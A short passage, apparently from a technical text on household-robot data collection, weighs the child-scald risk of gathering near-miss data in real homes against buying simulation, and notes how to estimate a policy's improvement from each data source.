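The harm done by collecting data can matter too. It is zero in the table because the robots would be working in those homes anyway. If they were there only to collect data, finding 37 near misses would take about 74 dangerous encounters, since the search catches half of them. One encounter in ten ends in a scald, so about seven children would be hurt. The net benefit in the first year would fall from 18 to 11, so the fourth purchase should be simulation.

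$\Delta$ is the hardest number to estimate. Developers can estimate it roughly by training a policy on a small batch from each source and testing each policy on the same real near misses, kept out of training. They should also compare options other than data, such as a lid for the pot.
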